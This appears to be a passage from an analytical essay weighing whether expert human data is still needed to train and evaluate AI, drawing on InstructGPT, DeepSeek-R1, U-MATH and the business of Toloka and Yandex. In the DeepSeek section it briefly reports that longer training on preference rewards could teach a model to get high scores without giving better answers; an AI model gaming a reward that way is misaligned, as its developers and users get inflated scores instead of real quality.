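The classic evidence that human data is useful comes from an OpenAI experiment, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text. The company hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 requests, and then to rank the model's own answers to about 33,000 requests from best to worst. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the example answers, and then with a reward model based on the rankings, to produce InstructGPT.

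People preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided.

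The choice of data mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. They compared these models and InstructGPT with a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27%. The contractors' data was evidently much closer to what OpenAI's customers wanted.

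Most of the judges had also helped produce the training data, so the model might only have learned their tastes. But a separate group of contractors who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers said they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group of people, not to "human values" in general.

This is strong evidence that human data is useful, but we can learn little from it about expert data. OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test for labeling work, and nearly half of the requests were for generated text, such as a short story. The researchers also didn't try using a model in place of the contractors, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people were irreplaceable.

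### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning without human demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without anyone demonstrating how. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model tried each problem 16 times. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its work in the required format, and nobody graded the reasoning. The researchers called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

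The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of thing it wrote in the four correct attempts. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from.

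On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor, when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions can limit a model's performance, partly because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work.

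This is good evidence against the idea that experts must write solutions for a model to imitate, at least where a program can check the answer. But R1-Zero still relied on a lot of human work. The underlying model had learned from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code, which the researchers credit with enabling it to produce plausible attempts at all. (Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so this material wasn't purely human.) Training also required problems with correct answers or tests.

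DeepSeek automated part of that work. For the full R1 model, it collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that didn't publish their tests. An older DeepSeek model wrote new tests, but the researchers needed programs already known to be right or wrong to filter out the tests that didn't work.

R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of this reasoning in a more natural style. A model then rewrote more of it, using their work as a guide, and people checked the results. An early version of R1 trained on a few thousand such examples scored 71.7% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

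However, DeepSeek used a model to produce preference data, whereas OpenAI had used contractors. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. In the final stage of training, which combined these preferences with other rewards, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. But a version of GPT-4 judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result shows that training partly on one model's preferences can raise the score another model gives, which is not quite the same as producing answers that people prefer.

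DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps. Guo and colleagues found that using them for more steps could teach the model to get high scores without giving better answers. They used human annotation where they had no reliable automatic signal, and named writing as a task where such a signal is hard to build.

They concluded that the key to better reasoning was "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier", and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. This is bad news for anyone selling worked solutions, but Toloka also sells hard problems and simulated workplaces with automatic checks. These may require fewer experts, since a model can practise on the same problem many times.

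Neither experiment directly tests Megorskaya's claim. A fair test would train the same model once on expert data and once on the best synthetic substitute, spend the same amount on each, and ask independent people to judge the results. OpenAI had no synthetic version to compare, and DeepSeek changed several things at once between R1-Zero and R1.

### Who writes the tests, and who marks them?

People might be needed for longer in evaluation than in training, because somebody has to check whether a model's answers are good. Some useful evidence comes from *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024), a test of 1,100 university mathematics problems that Toloka's researchers built with Gradarius, a company that supplies teaching material to American universities. Subject experts, not Toloka's crowd, had written the problems and solutions for real courses, and nobody had published them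 outside those courses.

The researchers started with tens of thousands of problems and sensibly used several small models to find the hardest, leaving people to check the problems and answers. Mathematicians at Toloka and staff at Gradarius then looked for mistakes, and university teachers checked that the problems were suitable for students.

In a revised version of the paper, the best model solved 93.1% of the text problems but only 58.5% of those with images. Chernyshev and colleagues acknowledged that the text part was already close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to distinguish them.

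They also tested how well models could mark solutions, using 1,084 solutions to 271 of the problems. Software from Gradarius confirmed about 60% of the answers as correct, and Toloka's mathematicians marked the rest by hand. They then gave each model a problem, the correct answer and a solution, and asked whether the solution was right. OpenAI's o1 did best, rejecting about 9% of the correct solutions and accepting about 11% of the wrong ones. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of mistake, was 90.1%.

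That is a lot of mistakes for a marker that was given the correct answer. Some of the errors were also systematic. The models tended to mark solutions by Meta's Llama more accurately than those by Alibaba's Qwen, and marking more solutions doesn't remove that kind of error. But the researchers chose problems for being difficult to mark, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is better evidence that somebody should check automatic marking than that it still fails one time in ten.

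Harder tests have not stayed difficult for long either. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from specialists in many fields, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model with access to tools. The tools make the comparison uneven, but the test has lost most of its original difficulty in less than two years. This helps companies like Toloka in the short run because labs need new tests, but it may hurt them in the long run, since each new test has to be harder than the last and fewer people can write one.

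The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. These judges are hard to replace because a client's project usually has no single correct answer. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. People still judge the work, but agents need much less help to do it.

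Mathematical proof is at the other extreme, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and a human expert adds nothing to that check. People may still have to decide what the result means. When Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography in November 2026, a panel of cryptographers assessed its new attack and found that it did not break the US encryption standards. "Verification" in Megorskaya's sense could include both checking a proof and interpreting the result, but in this case only the interpretation clearly needed people.

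### Did Toloka replace its own people?

Toloka has profited from using less human work. Nebius reported that Toloka's gross margin on generative AI services was in the high 40s to low 50s percent in the third quarter of 2024, so about half of the revenue was left after the direct costs of producing the data. Nebius credited production efficiencies, more automation and "the effective use of synthetic data".

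Toloka calls human input essential but earns more by replacing some of it, which is a little awkward. Megorskaya's argument allows for this if people move on to harder work as machines take over the easier work. If she is right, Toloka should have kept spending at least as much on people as before.

The 2024 figures fit her account fairly well. Toloka's revenue from generative AI more than quadrupled in a year. If half of that revenue went on direct costs, those costs were about twice the previous year's entire revenue from generative AI. Toloka's spending on this work must therefore have risen, unless it had been losing money very heavily on it before. Some of the increase may have gone on computing rather than experts.

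The later figures are less encouraging. Toloka's direct costs fell from $2.4 million a month in the first half of 2024 to about $2.1 million in early 2025. The 2024 figure included the old crowdsourcing business, so spending on experts could have grown even as the total fell. But direct costs in early 2025 were also higher than revenue, so either the good margins didn't last or Nebius had left some costs out when calculating them.

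Toloka has since built Tendem, a product based on the idea that people must check the results. Tendem's agent does jobs such as market research, then passes its work to a human expert, who verifies the facts and corrects mistakes. Megorskaya told Chowdhry that thousands of users were helping to show that this check makes up for the unreliability of agents working alone. If customers keep paying for the expert as agents improve, that would be better evidence for her claim than her own statements. The rapid progress on the *Remote Labor Index* suggests that this will be a demanding test.

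### What Yandex is paying for

Some evidence comes from Yandex, which is now separate from Volozh's group and pays for human data to train its own models. In September 2026 it planned to recruit up to 1,000 specialists to train its AI in fields such as finance, medicine and engineering, according to Черкесова's *Яндекс привлечёт до 1000 специалистов по обучению ИИ*.

A week later, ПРАЙМ's *"Яндекс" вложил в привлечение ИИ-тренеров около 3,5 миллиарда рублей* (2026) reported that Yandex had spent about 3.5 billion rubles (roughly $43 million) on AI trainers in 2026, up from 2 billion rubles in 2025. Yandex expected to have 2,500 trainers by the end of the year. The company said the quality of its models' answers now improves mainly when a specialist checks and corrects them.

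Megorskaya makes a similar claim, but Yandex has less reason to exaggerate because it pays for the experts. Its spending shows that it considers them worth the money, though it may not have tried every alternative. The spending doesn't show that an outside supplier like Toloka would get the business, since Yandex is recruiting the trainers itself.

The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in November that Yandex was ending contracts to label data for other companies (*Взять на разметку*, 2026). The work went through Yandex Tasks, the platform that replaced Toloka in Russia after the breakup. A source who knew of Yandex's notice to its partners said the company cited a shift to "internal needs". MWS AI and VisionLabs, both part of the telecoms group MTS, confirmed that the service had ended.

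Yandex denied that it was suspending labeling for outside clients and said the volume of labeling had doubled every year for several years. The two accounts may be compatible. The head of VisionLabs told Коммерсантъ that Yandex would no longer manage the work for his company. He said the company could still hire workers directly through the platform, but would have to prepare the projects, train the workers and check for careless work itself.

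The newspaper's sources disagreed about the reason. Some thought Yandex needed its engineers and computing power for more important projects, or that algorithms were gradually replacing manual labeling. Alexei Leron, an independent AI specialist, thought there was too little capacity for producing high-quality data. If Leron is right, good human data is scarce enough for a developer to keep its capacity for itself, which would support the view that a shortage can hold back progress. If algorithms are replacing manual labeling, the decision would count against that view. The reference to "internal needs" fits Leron's explanation slightly better than the one about algorithms, but it fits a shortage of engineers equally well. MWS AI said losing the service would not affect its business, because it already labels the data for its most important projects itself.
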